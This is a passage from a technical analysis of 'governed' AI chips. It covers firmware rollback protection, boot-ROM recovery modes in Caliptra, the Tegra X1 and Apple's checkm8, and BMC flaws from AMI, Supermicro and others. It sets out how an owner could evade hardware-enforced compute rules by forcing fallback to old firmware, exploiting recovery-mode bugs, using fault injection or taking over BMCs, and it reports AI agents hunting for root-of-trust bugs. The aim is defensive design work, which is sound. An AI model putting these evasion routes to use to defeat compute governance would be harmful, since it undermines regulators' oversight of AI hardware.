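For the first program in the chain, Nvidia provides 32 fuses that the device can use after it leaves the factory, and each increase uses one. If a governed chip also had 32 fuses and its rules changed every three months, it would run out of fuses after eight years.

### Version 8 in one partition, version 7 in the other

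Suppose a governed chip's version 7 firmware allows training runs on up to 10,000 chips, and version 8 lowers the limit to 1,000. The chip has installed version 8 in partition B and still has version 7 in partition A. The stored minimum version is 7.

If a fault stops version 8 from booting, the chip restarts from partition A, so the owner avoids a lockdown and the 10,000-chip limit still applies. The regulator has to wait for version 9 before the stricter limit takes effect, but it does not have to arrange an emergency unlock.

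If version 8 works but the owner dislikes the new limit, the same fallback helps only the owner. Someone with physical access might damage the copy in partition B or make it fail to start. The chip would then return to version 7, which has a valid signature and meets the minimum version. The chip's checks could not distinguish this from an honest failure. The owner could repeat this after every update. Under the DRIVE OS rule, the minimum would also never rise past 7, because partition A would still contain version 7.

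The background copy and the stored minimum change the outcome in both cases:

| Versions in the partitions | Minimum | If version 8 is faulty | If the owner dislikes version 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 7 | 7 | The chip falls back to version 7 | The owner can force a fallback to version 7 |
| 8 and 8 | 7 | Both copies have the fault, but a technician can install version 7 or 9 | The owner can reinstall version 7 |
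| 8 and 8 | 8 | Both copies have the fault, and only version 9 can help | The chip refuses version 7 |
| 8 and 7 | 8 | The chip has a working version 7 but refuses to run it | The chip refuses version 7 |

Raising the minimum firmware version to 8 stops the reluctant owner from going back to an earlier version, but it also leaves the honest owner stuck until version 9 arrives, because the chip can check which version it is about to run but not why someone wants to go back to it. A designer can still change when the fallback disappears, how long it lasts, or what it can do.

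### Raising the minimum after a health check

The chip could keep version 7 until it had confirmed that version 8 worked, and only then make the background copy and raise the minimum version. Other devices already run simple checks of this kind. RDK Central's specification for video devices such as set-top boxes requires the start-up program to keep a separate count of remaining attempts for each copy of the firmware, with a recommended maximum of three. The program lowers the count before each attempt, and the firmware resets it after a successful start. A hardware timer restarts the device if the firmware freezes.

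A device can also test more than whether it starts. Jetson, Nvidia's line of small computers for robots and other machines, can run a customer-written test, according to the forum thread *Rootfs slot falls to unbootable status*. If the test fails, the device restarts without confirming the update. A governed chip could test whether version 8 accepts a valid licence, blocks a job above the limit and runs an ordinary job correctly.

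A one-week trial would have missed the bug that appeared after 60 days, but a trial long enough to catch it would have left the old rules available for two months.

A reluctant owner could also make the test fail every time, so the minimum never rose. Letting customers supply their own test is sensible on a robot, but it would give the owner of a governed chip a veto over new rules. Even a test written by the chip's maker could depend on conditions the owner controls. DRIVE OS, for example, postpones burning a fuse if the voltage or temperature is unsuitable and tries again at the next start. A health check protects honest owners from a bad update, but it needs a deadline to be much use against dishonest ones.

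### A fallback that expires

Version 7 could work for a limited time after a fallback, say seven days, and then stop. If new rules arrived every three months and the owner forced a fallback each time, the owner could run the chip under out-of-date rules for at most 28 days a year. An honest owner would have a week to get a repair. If the maker took ten days to release version 9, the chip would sit idle for three days.

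The chip would need a way to measure the seven days. It could count down clock cycles, as with a licence allowance, but the count would have to survive a power cut, or the owner could restart the count by switching the chip off. If the chip burned one fuse for each day of fallback, four seven-day fallbacks a year would use 28 fuses, or 140 over five years, which may be more than the chip has to spare.

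FlexHEG's licences carry a minimum firmware version, so they could set the deadline without extra fuses. If a chip had fallen back to version 7, the issuer would have to decide whether version 8 was really faulty before renewing the chip's licence. The issuer might ask for the damaged firmware or check whether the same fault had appeared at other data centres.

### A fallback that can only fetch an update

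The second partition could instead contain a small program that downloads, verifies and installs an update but cannot run any AI work. The owner would gain nothing by forcing a fallback, because the chip could not run AI work until it had a current version. The program would have to refuse to install version 7, or the owner could use it to restore the old rules.

This is the strictest option, and a faulty update would harm honest owners the most. If version 8 failed on 100,000 chips, all of them would stop until the maker released version 9, and restoring them would take more time. According to Nvidia's notes for the DGX B300, recovery can take more than 20 minutes when all eight AI chips in a server are in recovery mode. At eight chips per server, 100,000 chips would fill 12,500 servers. A team recovering 50 servers at a time, with each group taking 20 minutes, would need about three and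 a half days.

The small program must also be able to reach whoever supplies the repair. In the forum post *Xavier NX A/B Failover*, a user describes destroying the system in partition B to test whether the device would switch to A. The device instead started from a separate recovery partition, and the user's remote tools could not repair it from there. The user then edited the start-up code to remove that fallback. The owner of a governed chip would not have that option, so the maker would have to test the repair route before selling the chip. In a server, the BMC could deliver the update, although BMCs have had security flaws.

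Operators would also need to know when a chip was waiting for repair. On the DGX B300, a network card's health status could remain "OK" after the card had entered recovery mode. Nvidia fixed this error in a later release.

A governed chip could use all three remedies. If version 8 failed, the chip would run version 7 for seven days and then switch to the program that can only fetch an update. If version 8 started normally, the chip would delete version 7 and raise the minimum version once it passed a health check, or after seven days if it kept failing the check. The chip would need room for three images instead of two, since the update-fetching program could not share a partition with version 7. Its maker would also need to be able to fix most faulty firmware within a week.

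## Boot-time recovery modes: Caliptra, the Tegra X1 and Apple's boot ROM

A chip can lose every copy of its firmware, for example when a bad update reaches both partitions or someone erases the flash memory. Automatic fallback then fails, and only the boot ROM code is left. If the boot ROM can load firmware only from flash, the chip is unusable until someone reprograms or replaces the flash by hand. Makers therefore add a recovery mode to the boot ROM that lets the chip receive firmware through a cable or from another chip on the circuit board.

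Recovery mode also makes the boot ROM larger and easier to attack. The ROM needs code to run the connection, interpret messages and store the incoming image, and much of this code runs before the chip has checked any signature. Anyone who can reach the connection can send this code any data. A mistake in the code will be in every chip sold with that ROM, and no update can remove it.

### How Caliptra receives an image

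Caliptra is an open-source root of trust that chipmakers can build into data-centre chips. It began in the Open Compute Project. CHIPS Alliance, an open-source hardware organisation, now hosts its code. The draft specification for version 2.1, CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, describes two modes. In passive mode, Caliptra checks its own firmware and reports any failure, but the chipmaker has to provide recovery by other means. In subsystem mode, Caliptra also handles recovery, with the help of a second small processor that runs the chipmaker's code.

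Subsystem mode follows the Open Compute Project's standard for secure firmware recovery. CHIPS Alliance's *Recovery flow* sets out the exchange between the chip and an outside controller, usually the server's BMC:

1. The chip reports that it is ready for a recovery image and gives the number of the image it wants.
2. The controller reads this status, clears the chip's receiving buffer and tells the chip how large the image will be.
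3. The controller sends the image in chunks of up to 256 bytes. If the buffer is full, the chip rejects the next chunk and the controller has to wait. A checksum on each transfer catches transmission errors.
4. When the whole image has arrived, the chip reports that it is waiting for activation.
5. The controller orders activation.
6. The chip verifies the image. If the image passes, the chip runs it and either asks for the next image or reports success. If the image fails, the chip reports an error and the controller abandons the recovery.

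The baseboard management controller (BMC) controls when the chip tries an image, but the chip checks the image's signature before running it. A hacked BMC could withhold the image or send an old one that the chip would still accept, but it could not make the chip run an unsigned image if the signature check works.

Caliptra receives three images this way: its own firmware, a signed manifest that lists the hashes of other approved firmware, and the firmware for the second processor. That processor then fetches everything else the chip needs, and Caliptra checks each piece against the manifest. A governed chip's rules would probably be in one of those pieces, so whoever signed the manifest would decide which rules the chip could run.

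In subsystem mode, Caliptra goes through these steps every time it starts, even when nothing has failed. Operators would therefore notice a broken recovery path at the next restart, whereas a recovery mode that nobody has used for years may fail when someone needs it. The drawback is that the chip cannot start without a controller to send the images.

A maker can remove this dependence by supplying the images from inside the chip. In CHIPS Alliance's *AXI driven Caliptra recovery flow*, the second processor copies the image from a memory chip and passes it to the same recovery interface. Caliptra's own boot code does not need to change. A governed chip could use its memory chip for ordinary starts and the BMC if the memory is damaged, but the designer would have to protect both routes.

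Both routes rely on the second processor's boot ROM, which sets up the recovery interface. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Manufacturer Control Unit (MCU) Firmware and SDK* provides a framework for this ROM, but each chip maker writes its own version. Two chips with identical copies of Caliptra could therefore have different flaws in their recovery paths.

### Whose signatures the image needs

Both the vendor, which makes the chip, and the owner, such as a cloud company, must sign Caliptra's firmware. The firmware image carries both parties' public keys. To check that the vendor's keys are genuine, the boot ROM hashes the list of those keys and compares the result with a hash that the vendor stored in fuses at the factory. It then verifies both signatures and checks that the firmware matches the signed hashes.

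The vendor's list can hold up to four keys for conventional signatures, plus a separate set for signatures that should withstand quantum computers. If a thief steals one of the four, the vendor can revoke it by burning a fuse and sign with the next. This improves on the embedded off-switch, whose key nobody can replace. But each chip has to burn its own fuse, so a chip that was switched off, or whose owner blocked the command, would keep accepting signatures made with the stolen key. The thief could then sell the owner a recovery image that the chip would accept.

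The fuses can also hold a hash of the owner's key, but this is optional. If the fuses are blank, the ROM accepts whatever owner key comes with the image and records it in a certificate, so others can see whose key the chip used. If they hold a hash, the chip refuses firmware that was not signed with the matching key.

Requiring the owner's signature lets a cloud company veto its supplier's firmware, which is useful if someone hacks or coerces the supplier. On a governed chip, it would also let the owner reject every update that tightened the rules. A designer could give this second key to a regulator instead. The maker and the regulator would then both have to sign, so neither could unlock a chip alone. But if either lost its keys, nobody could issue a repair for a new fault.

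Some owners may want to sell their chips, which is difficult if the owner's key is permanently stored in fuses. The framework for the second processor therefore lets the chip keep that key in a protected record that can be changed. If the chip is locked to an owner and the record is missing or corrupt, the boot ROM tries to restore it from a backup or through a challenge that an authorised party must answer, depending on the maker's policy. If that fails, the chip stops with a fatal error, even if its firmware is intact.

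### Rollback protection during recovery

Caliptra applies rollback protection to recovery images too. The signed part of each image includes a security version number. The boot ROM rejects any image whose number is below the minimum in the chip's fuses, even if all its signatures are valid. This is stricter than NIST's draft guideline, which only recommends guarding against old versions during recovery.

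The security version number is separate from the release number. A maker can give releases 7 and 8 the same security version, so operators can move between them freely. CHIPS Alliance considers the ability to return to an earlier release critical for the largest cloud companies. When a release fixes a serious flaw, the maker raises the security version, and once a chip has updated its fuses, it will not run the earlier releases again.

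A governed chip's maker would have to treat a change of rules like a security fix. Otherwise, a Caliptra-style boot ROM would accept version 4 from the earlier example, which predates the cap on training runs. The maker could still let owners go back to an earlier version after an update that only fixed bugs or improved performance.

The specification requires room for at least 64 increases in the minimum version, and its current list of fuses sets aside 128 bits for Caliptra's firmware. If a maker issued new rules every three months, 64 increases would last 16 years. The manifest has its own minimum version, also with 128 bits, so the maker could block old rules without using up the increases available for Caliptra's firmware.

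Caliptra has a fuse that disables its own rollback check, because some makers prefer to manage rollback in a separate root of trust elsewhere on the circuit board. A maker can burn this fuse at the factory or allow someone to burn it later. On a governed chip, the burned fuse would be a permanent override, since the chip would accept any old release that still had valid signatures. Caliptra includes the fuse's state in the measurements it reports, so a regulator that checked them could find out whether it had been burned. It would be safer not to allow anyone to burn the fuse after the chip leaves the factory.

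### Debug unlock and returned chips

A production chip's debug port is normally closed, because it can give direct access to the processor and registers. To open the port and examine a failed chip, an engineer must prove they hold an authorised key. The key's hash is stored in fuses, and the second processor's ROM is supposed to check that nobody has altered its working copy of the hash.

Before Caliptra opens the port, it clears its secrets. It then replaces the secret from which it derives its identity with a well-known debugging value, and its certificate marks the chip as in debug mode. The engineer can examine the chip but cannot use it to impersonate a normal one. The real secret stays in the fuses, and a full restart with the port closed makes it available again. Debug unlock is therefore reversible, unlike the FlexHEG tamper response, which permanently erases the identity key.

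A governed chip that loses its identity in debug mode might be unable to prove what it was doing but still able to train a model. To keep the debug key from serving as an override key, the designer would have to switch off the AI cores in debug mode or make them depend on a secret that Caliptra clears.

The specification mentions returned chips only in passing and gives no procedure for repairing them. It does warn that someone could copy a chip's secrets after the sale, for example while the chip is away for repair. An owner can add its own random data to the chip's fuses, which the chip uses to derive a second identity. This protects the owner if someone copied the factory secret before the sale, but not if someone later copies both that secret and the owner's data.

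There are only two slots for such data. If a regulator filled one when it first registered a governed chip, it could fill the second after a repair and register the chip under a new identity. After a second repair, no slot would be left. The chip would still work, but the regulator would have to trust that nobody at the repair workshop had copied the chip's secrets.

### What reviewers found in Caliptra

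Microsoft hired the security company NCC Group to examine Caliptra in August and September 2023. Two consultants spent 30 person-days on the code. *Caliptra Security Assessment* (Kisliakov, Puncer Kugler et al., 2023) reports a high-risk flaw in the boot ROM code that verifies firmware. The ROM used a hashing circuit that other parts of the chip could access. A malicious component could interfere with it so that the ROM verified a clean image but ran a malicious one.

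Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, because something changes after the device makes a check but before it relies on the result. The attacker needs no stolen key or forged signature. On a governed chip, an owner who had taken control of another component could have used such a flaw to load firmware without the rules.

The Caliptra team fixed the flaw in the source code. NCC Group tested the fixes in the week of 9 October 2023, found one further problem, and confirmed by 13 October that the team had corrected everything in the report. The timing of such a review matters because a source code fix cannot reach a chip that already has the faulty ROM.

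The consultants also warned about fault injection, in which an attacker disturbs a chip, such as by briefly changing its voltage, so that it skips an instruction or misreads a value. Caliptra's software defences covered only some important functions. The Caliptra team added more, but Kisliakov and colleagues point out that these defences only lower an attacker's success rate, and someone who has the device can keep trying, so they recommend sensors in the hardware. This advice is especially important for governed chips, because their owners may have thousands of identical chips and years to experiment.

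In *MJOLNIR*, MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to look for bugs in three open-source roots of trust: Caliptra, OpenPRoT and OpenTitan (a security chip design used in Google's Chromebooks). One agent first reads a project's documents and code and summarises what each part is supposed to trust. Other agents read the source files one at a time and report suspected bugs. Another agent merges duplicates, and a sceptical reviewer then rejects reports that the code does not support. A further agent tries to reproduce each remaining bug in the project's own test system, and the reviewer examines the result.

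Maintainers confirmed 64 of the findings as previously unknown security-relevant bugs. This total may include the same bug more than once, because 37 of the findings came from nine scans of the same Caliptra firmware and the researchers did not remove repeats between scans. The other 27 came from five other targets, each scanned once. The definition of a bug also covers missing safeguards that an attacker could exploit only in combination with something else, such as fault injection.

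Precision, the share of reported findings that proved to be real, was high on Caliptra's main firmware. All 24 findings were real with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, as were all three with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 10 of the 12 sampled with Gemini 4 Argon. Simpler agents that used Gemini 3.8 Flash without the project summary or the review stages had a precision of 67 to 79 per cent.

These figures depend on judgement. Three Caliptra maintainers assessed the findings without knowing which system had produced them. When more than one assessed the same finding, they agreed only about half the time, roughly what chance would produce. One gave more weight to whether an attacker could exploit the bug by itself, and another to missing safeguards. The researchers settled 26 disputes by going back to the source code. Without the disputed findings, Gemini 3.8 Flash would still have had a perfect score, on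 18 findings.

Despite their high precision, the agents missed at least half of the bugs in a separate test on 34 known Caliptra bugs. The system found 10 with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 17 with Gemini 4 Argon. Results also varied between scans. Over five scans of the same firmware with Gemini 3.8 Flash, 16 of 25 distinct issues appeared only once. A single scan that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that a boot ROM is safe.

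The researchers are withholding details of the 64 findings until the projects have fixed them, so it is unclear whether any concerns recovery. Nine were in a group of files that includes the boot ROM of Caliptra's second processor, which sets up the recovery interface, but the group also contains communication code with other uses.

Caliptra's list of 34 known bugs includes another time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, CVE-2026-11835, three years after NCC Group found the first. It could let an attacker bypass secure boot in subsystem mode, where firmware arrives through the recovery interface. At least five other bugs affected debug unlock. In one, Caliptra did not check that an unlock token was meant for that chip. In another, it could accept an unlock request when the fuses for the authorised key's hash were blank or erased. The Caliptra project fixed all 34 between April and October 2026,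 but only new chips can have a corrected boot ROM.

Scans like these are also cheap, with one scan of Caliptra's main firmware costing between about $8 and $180, depending on the AI model. MacDonald and colleagues have published their tool, so makers can run it before they manufacture a chip. Owners can also run it afterwards, using better models each year on boot ROM code that cannot change. A governed chip meant to last five years therefore has to withstand the bug-finding tools available in its fifth year.

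### The Tegra X1's recovery mode

Nvidia's Tegra X1 is a mobile processor best known from the Nintendo Switch games console. When the chip cannot find valid firmware, its boot ROM enters a recovery mode and waits for a program over USB. A user can also put the chip into this mode. The ROM is supposed to check the program's signature before running it.

In April 2018, Kate Temkin and the hacking group ReSwitched published a flaw in this mode (CVE-2018-6242). Another group, fail0verflow, had found it independently. The USB code did not properly limit how much data it copied, so an attacker could overflow a buffer, overwrite neighbouring memory and take control of the processor. The attacker's code could run before the ROM reached the signature check, so the check itself was not at fault.

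The flaw affected the Tegra X1 and earlier Tegra chips with the same recovery code, but not the later Tegra X2. Affected devices included the Nintendo Switch, Nvidia's Shield TV media player and Jetson TX1 computer, and Google's Pixel C tablet. Nintendo had sold nearly 15 million Switches by the end of 2017.

Nvidia had designed the Tegra to read small patches from fuses at startup and apply them to the boot ROM's code. But the final step of production locked the fuses, so makers could burn patches only at the factory and could not fix consoles already sold. From mid-2018, new Switches came with a factory patch, and in 2019 Nintendo moved to a revised version of the chip with corrected code.

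The maker of a governed chip could leave such fuses open so that it could repair a boot ROM flaw after sale. The repair would need its own signature check, in code that might also have flaws. Anyone who could authorise a patch could also use it to remove the check on firmware signatures, so the patch key would be at least as powerful as the key that signs firmware. Caliptra's specification allows patches from fuses and requires the chip to record any it loads before Caliptra's firmware. A regulator could then at least see that someone had applied one.

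Exploiting the Tegra flaw required physical access to the USB connection. The flaw did not expose Nvidia's or Nintendo's private signing keys, so attackers could not use it to sign firmware for other devices. It also left the boot ROM unchanged, so the chip went back to checking signatures after a full restart, and the user had to repeat the attack. While the attack lasted, it gave the attacker control early enough in the boot process to read secrets stored in the chip.

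### Apple's checkm8

The boot ROM in Apple's phones has a similar recovery mode, called device firmware update (DFU) mode, which lets a computer restore a phone over USB. In September 2019, a researcher known as axi0mX published checkm8, an attack on this mode. It exploits a use-after-free flaw, in which a program keeps using memory after releasing it. An attacker who controls what the released memory contains can make the ROM run unsigned code.

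Checkm8 works on chips from the A5 to the A11, which Apple used in iPhones from the 4S (2011) to the X (2017). It also affects many iPads and other Apple devices from those years. The T2 security chip in some Macs is vulnerable too, because Apple based it on the A10.

Apple used similar USB code in the boot ROM and in a later stage of start-up that it could update. According to axi0mX, Apple fixed the flaw in the later stage in test versions of iOS 12 in the summer of 2018, and comparing the old and new code showed where the flaw was in the boot ROM. Apple could not fix the boot ROMs of phones it had already sold. Its A12 chip, which went on sale that September, was not vulnerable.

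The maker of a governed chip could face the same dilemma. Sharing code between the boot ROM and later firmware means less code to review. But if someone finds a flaw in the shared code, the maker must either leave the later firmware vulnerable or publish a fix that reveals the permanent flaw in the ROM.

Like the Tegra attack, checkm8 requires a cable and lasts only until the phone restarts. It does not reveal the user's passcode. On phones with a Secure Enclave, a separate processor that guards encryption keys, a thief can use checkm8 to run unsigned code but still has to get past the Secure Enclave to read the user's encrypted data, such as messages.

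### Why an owner can live with these limits

Requiring a cable protects a phone or console from strangers on the internet, but it does little to restrain the owner of a governed chip, who has the machine and may employ the technicians. If the recovery interface connects to a BMC, as Caliptra's can, the owner doesn't need to plug anything in and could use the BMC to repeat an attack on every chip in the data centre.

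Having to repeat the attack after each restart is not much of an obstacle either. Servers can run for weeks or months without restarting, and a training run may finish in that time. Connecting a cable after every restart might be tedious for a phone user, but a data centre could automate it.

The separate processor is a more useful defence. Checkm8 took over the iPhone's main processor, but the Secure Enclave still held the keys. A governed chip could likewise put its licence check in hardware that the boot ROM does not control, as the embedded off-switch does. An owner who took over the boot ROM could then run any firmware, but the AI cores would still stop when their allowance ran out. The owner could, however, remove a rule that exists only in firmware, such as a cap on the size of a training run.

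Apple strengthened this separation after checkm8 appeared. In iOS 14, released in 2020, the Secure Enclave on some of the affected phones does not unlock the user's data if the phone has started from DFU mode. Recovery still works, because restoring a phone does not require its old data, but an attacker who gets in through recovery mode can no longer reach that data. On the A10 chip, however, attackers could get round this defence with a separate flaw in the Secure Enclave's own boot ROM, which Apple could not patch either.

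A governed chip could follow the same rule. After starting in recovery mode, it could install firmware but could not do AI work until it restarted normally. The licence hardware would need a reliable signal that the chip had used recovery mode, sent by a circuit that a compromised boot ROM could not alter.

This rule would not suit Caliptra's subsystem mode, in which every start goes through the recovery interface. Its licence hardware would instead have to check which firmware the chip had loaded. Caliptra measures that firmware and can report the result, but the boot ROM takes the first measurement. An attacker who had taken over the ROM might be able to make it report approved firmware while the chip ran something else.

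## Baseboard management controllers as a recovery channel

A chip in recovery mode needs something to send it firmware, and in a data centre that is usually the baseboard management controller (BMC). The US cybersecurity agency CISA (2023) notes that BMCs work even when the server is shut down. They have their own processor, operating system and network connection, and they run on standby power, which is available whenever the server is plugged in.

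BMCs let administrators repair a crashed server remotely. According to SC Media's *IPMI bug in BMCs found after 22 years, exposes 24,000-plus servers*, a BMC can switch the power on or off, open a console, mount virtual media and change firmware. The console shows what a screen attached to the server would show. Virtual media is a disk image that the server treats as a plugged-in drive. For example, an administrator might read the error on the console, restart the server from a virtual disk and reinstall the damaged software.

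In AI servers, the BMC also delivers firmware to the AI chips. On the DGX B300, the operator sends the BMC a single package for the tray that holds the chips. Nvidia says the update covers the chips' start-up firmware, the switches that connect the chips, the ERoTs and the FPGA.

A later step in the same procedure resets the BMC to its factory settings, including a default password printed in the guide. The operator then has to set a new password and may need to restore the network address. If a governed chip's rules were stored in the BMC's settings, this routine maintenance could erase them.

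### What a BMC can do to a chip that checks signatures

A BMC can restart a governed chip or cut its power. As with Caliptra, it can also withhold an image or send an old one, but it can't make a chip that checks signatures itself run unsigned firmware. It can deliver a licence but not create one, because it lacks the private key. It also can't repair a broken circuit or restore an identity key that a tamper sensor has erased.

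Eclypsium, a firmware security company, warns in *A Historic First* that an attacker who controls a BMC could permanently damage hardware by raising its voltage. The attacker might also be able to use the voltage for fault injection, although Petrie and Aarne note that this requires disturbing the voltage at the exact moment of the signature check. A BMC may not be able to time a change that precisely, but a governed chip would be safer if its own hardware limited the voltage.

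### The AMI MegaRAC authentication bypass

Many server makers buy their BMC software, MegaRAC, from AMI. In March 2025, Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in MegaRAC, CVE-2024-54085, with the maximum severity score of 10. An attacker could send a request that appeared to come from the server MegaRAC managed, and so gain administrator access without a password.

The Hacker News (2025) listed HPE's Cray XD670, an Asus server and products from ASRock Rack as confirmed to have the vulnerability. SecurityWeek's *Critical AMI BMC Vulnerability Exposes Servers to Disruption, Takeover* reported that Lenovo servers were also affected. Eclypsium found more than 1,000 potentially vulnerable MegaRAC controllers on the public internet, and someone already inside a company's network could probably reach many more.

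An attacker could install malware, alter firmware or disable the motherboard. Administrators can use the management network to rescue thousands of servers at once, and an attacker could use it just as quickly to send commands to every other BMC on it and keep all the servers restarting. The operators would have no way to stop the restarts remotely.

AMI released a patch on 11 March 2025, but each server maker then had to add it to its own firmware. HPE had done so by 20 March and Lenovo did so on 17 April, according to BeyondMachines' *Critical authentication bypass vulnerability in AMI MegaRAC BMC software* (2025). Dell's servers were unaffected because Dell uses its own controller. Installing the patch required downtime, which an operator might want to postpone during a long training run.

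On 25 June, 106 days after AMI's patch, CISA (2025) added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. It was the first BMC flaw on the list, according to Eclypsium. NIST's *CVE-2024-54085* gives a deadline of 16 July for applying the fix or other protections. Neither CISA nor Eclypsium identified the attackers or described what they did with their access.

### Three attempts to fix Supermicro's image check

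Supermicro's BMCs check the signature on new BMC firmware before they install it. SecurityWeek reported that a researcher at Nvidia found a way around this check, tracked as CVE-2024-10237. Tenable's *CVE-2024-10237* (2025) names one affected motherboard, the MBD-X12DPG-OA6.

The BMC's signature check used information in the firmware image to decide which parts of the image the signature should cover. By changing that information, an attacker could make the BMC accept altered firmware without stealing a signing key. The altered firmware could then control both the BMC and the server's operating system, and would remain after a restart.

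Supermicro released a fix in January 2025, but the security company Binarly found a way around it. Ivanov (2025), in *Broken Trust*, also reported a similar flaw in other Supermicro products. Binarly then bypassed the fixes for both:

| Fix released | Flaws it addressed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | CVE-2024-10237 | Binarly bypassed the fix |
| September 2025 | CVE-2025-7937 (the bypass) and CVE-2025-6198 (the similar flaw) | Binarly bypassed both fixes |
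| January 2026 | CVE-2025-12006 and CVE-2025-12007 (the new bypasses) | Binarly judged the flaws fixed |

One of the final two bypasses worked even when the BMC's root of trust was switched on. In *Have you patched?*, Ivanov (2026) examined the January 2026 fixes on two motherboards and concluded that they worked, with two reservations. First, Supermicro had not changed its signing key, so old, flawed firmware still had a valid signature and only the other checks kept it out. Second, on one board, the new check ran in the BMC's ordinary operating system, whereas the earlier check ran in a more protected environment. An attacker with full control of that operating system might be able to skip the new check.

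The new checks also reject Supermicro's own older firmware, because its contents are arranged differently. They therefore act as rollback protection, with the usual drawback that an owner whose latest version is faulty cannot go back to the older firmware.

### BMC flaws in 2026

Cisco disclosed a flaw in how its BMC handled password changes, which could let a remote attacker become an administrator without logging in. *Critical authentication vulnerability discovered in Cisco Server Management module*, a notice on an Azerbaijani government site, reports that Cisco has released updates.

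In July, researchers at Lava reported that more than 24,000 servers on the public internet were leaking scrambled passwords, which attackers could try to crack offline. The leak comes from a weakness in IPMI 2.0, a 2004 protocol for managing servers. One security executive told SC Media that a third of the affected servers still had default or easily guessed passwords.

HD Moore, a founder of the security company runZero, presented 123 BMC flaws across eight vendors at the DEF CON security conference in August. According to Network World's *Out of band, out of mind*, attackers could previously get into about 12 per cent of the BMCs on internal networks without cracking a password. The new flaws raised that share to about a third. These figures come from runZero's customers, so they may not be typical of AI data centres, but some of the exposed BMCs had no password and managed servers with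 a million dollars' worth of AI chips.

Some of the flaws were in OpenBMC, an open-source alternative to software like AMI's. *Lights Out*, published in September by a runZero researcher (todb, 2026), gives details of them. Open code would let a regulator inspect a BMC's software, but these flaws show that the login system can still contain serious mistakes.

### Carrying firmware or judging it

A BMC can carry signed firmware to a governed chip and leave the chip to check it, or it can check the firmware itself and have the chip trust the result. The AMI and Supermicro flaws would have very different effects in these two designs:

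| Flaw | If the BMC only carries firmware | If the BMC decides what is valid |
|---|---|---|
| AMI: an outsider becomes an administrator | The outsider can block recovery or send an old image that the chip still accepts | The outsider may also be able to change the rules, if administrators can alter the BMC's checks |
| Supermicro: an administrator installs altered BMC firmware | The administrator can block recovery, but the chip still rejects unsigned firmware | The altered BMC can approve firmware without the rules |

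Neither case involved a governed chip, and Supermicro's check protected the BMC's own firmware, not an AI chip's. But the Supermicro case shows how a device's firmware check can fail even while the maker's signing key remains secret.

The severity scores would be misleading for a governed chip. The Supermicro flaws scored only 7.2, partly because an attacker needs administrator rights or has to trick an administrator into installing the firmware. The chip owner's staff already have those rights, so the AMI flaw would give them little new access, but the Supermicro flaws could let them replace the software that enforces the rules.

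If a BMC only relays firmware to the chip, an owner could also set it to discard every update. FlexHEG's expiring licences would defeat this, but they would also let an outsider who had taken over the BMCs lock every chip in the data centre by blocking new licences, without forging anything.

The remedy is a second way to deliver licences, such as through the server's main processor. The chip checks each licence itself, so a second route would not let anyone use a forged licence, although the code that receives the licences could have flaws.

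### Putting the rules in a replaceable module

Petrie and Aarne suggest that a modified BMC could serve as FlexHEG's guarantee processor. In many newer servers the BMC sits on a card called a Datacenter Secure Control Module (DC-SCM), which operators can replace without replacing the motherboard. Makers can also use the same card with different motherboards. Nvidia's NVL72 racks use a slightly smaller version with the same electrical connections.

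Petrie and Aarne give four reasons to put the rules there:

- The module matters less to the AI chips' performance than other components do, so engineers could probably change it with less disruption.
- It would be relatively easy to replace with a version built for FlexHEG.
- It already receives information about the board, such as how much power it uses.
- It might be possible to let it read the AI chips' memory directly.

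A separate module could also be ready sooner, because it could go into existing servers. Petrie and Aarne estimate that if chip makers built FlexHEG into new AI chips, those chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI development.

Their main objection is that the module is not on the path that carries the AI chips' data, so an attacker could more easily feed it false readings. A module might detect high power use by a server without being able to distinguish training one large model from answering customers' questions. If it read the chips' memory through other components, an attacker who controlled those components could alter the data it received. Petrie and Aarne consider the network card a strong candidate because it sits on the main path between servers and has access to the data passing through it.

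If the module is easy to replace, the owner can also easily swap it for an ordinary BMC. To prevent this, the AI chips would have to stop working unless they regularly received signed messages from the approved module. FlexHEG's enclosure could also hold the module in place, but Petrie and Aarne would prefer an enclosure that nobody can open once it is closed, which would remove much of the advantage of a replaceable module.

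### When the enforcer is also the rescuer

If the BMC enforces the rules and also delivers repairs, one fault can lock the chip and remove the means of unlocking it. Suppose the AI chips in a server need a signed message from the BMC every hour, and a faulty update stops the BMC from starting. The chips will lock within an hour, and the operator won't be able to send new firmware through the BMC as they normally would.

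If a BMC fails, a second copy of its firmware might restore it. Otherwise, someone has to replace the module by hand. If the chips accepted any replacement, the owner could install one without the rules. If they accepted only registered modules, the data centre would need a stock of registered spares. Assuming each server has one module and eight AI chips, a fault that disabled 1 per cent of the modules in a data centre with 12,500 servers would require 125 spares and leave 1,000 chips idle until technicians had installed them all.

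The designer could instead let the chips keep running when the BMC stops communicating. This would protect an honest owner from a failed BMC, but an owner who wanted to evade the rules could unplug the BMC.

The combined design also exposes the rules to flaws in the other services a BMC needs, such as its login system, remote console and update service. In *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure*, Nvidia's security researchers report finding 18 vulnerabilities in data-centre BMC firmware and building nine working exploits.

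A safer design would enforce the rules on a separate processor, with its own firmware and keys, and use an ordinary BMC only to carry messages and images. A technician could then replace a broken BMC with any working one, because the chip would not trust it. The two processors could share a module as long as the BMC could not change the other processor's code. Ivanov found that Supermicro put its new check in a less protected part of the BMC, which shows that a later repair can weaken this kind of separation.

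The separate processor could fail too, and the BMC could then send it a signed image only if the processor's own recovery code still worked. The design therefore needs more hardware and a second recovery mode, but it lets the owner's administrators control repairs without also controlling the rules.

### When the management network fails too

A working BMC can still be unreachable. According to Network World, many servers have a single network port that the BMC shares with the main system, so one broken cable can cut off both. Supermicro's *Best Practices BMC Security* recommends a dedicated management port, or at least a separate virtual network if the port is shared. Even with dedicated ports, the ordinary and management networks may share some equipment or services elsewhere.

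On 4 October 2021, Facebook lost both its primary and out-of-band networks. The outage took down Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp for more than five hours, according to Data Center Frontier's *Facebook*. Santosh Janardhan, the company's vice-president of infrastructure, explained the outage the next day in *More details about the Oct. 4 Facebook outage* (Facebook, 2021).

During routine maintenance, someone issued a command to check the capacity of the network that connects Facebook's data centres. The command disconnected all the data centres. An auditing tool should have blocked it, but a bug prevented that.

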